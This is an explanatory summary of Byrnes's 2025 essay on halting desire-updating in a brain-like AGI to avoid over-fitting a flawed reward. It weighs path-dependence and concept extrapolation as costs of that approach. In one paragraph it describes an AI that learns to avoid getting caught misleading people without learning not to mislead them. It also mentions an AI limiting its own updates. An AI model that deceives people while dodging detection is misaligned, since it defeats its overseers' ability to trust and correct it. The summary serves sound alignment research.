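If long training carries a learner towards a wrong maximum, a designer might stop part of the training on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) examines this option for a hypothetical future AI that he thinks would work somewhat like a human brain. One learning process would update its beliefs about the world, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Another would adjust its desires to fit the reward, much as enjoying a new hobby changes what a person wants. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit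 the reward, including any mistakes in the reward. Byrnes therefore considers switching off or limiting the second process while the first continues.

Byrnes's proposal differs from a KL penalty, which keeps behaviour close to a starting policy, because Byrnes wants the AI to be free to find new ways of acting on desires that stay fixed. It also differs from Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which relies on a known limit to how far the proxy and the goal diverge.

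Byrnes argues that stopping the updates after a set time won't work, because the AI may not learn the good desire first. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since the reward directly reflects people's annoyance at catching a lie. So the designer would have to block some updates and allow others. He thinks human compassion may work like this. People learn it from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it whenever they could benefit by harming someone far away.

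An AI could also limit its own updates, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so he won't get addicted. That helps if its current desires are good and does harm if they're bad, which is the same danger as with early habits.

Byrnes names two drawbacks of stopping early. The smaller is path-dependence. If an AI's desires stop changing partway through learning, they depend on the order of its experiences, the quirks of its learning algorithm and perhaps even the random numbers used at the start. If the AI instead ended up maximising its reward, people could at least study the reward and try to predict what scores highly.

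The larger part is what Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. Suppose designers manage to fix a desire for "human flourishing" in the AI. That concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology will create situations where only some of them apply. A person in such a situation can keep consulting their moral feelings until they reach a view. An AI whose desires no longer update, and which never had human social instincts, has nothing similar to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or become indifferent. Byrnes expects the resulting mistakes to be blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. Other researchers expect a slower drift or a future that is merely less good than it could have been.
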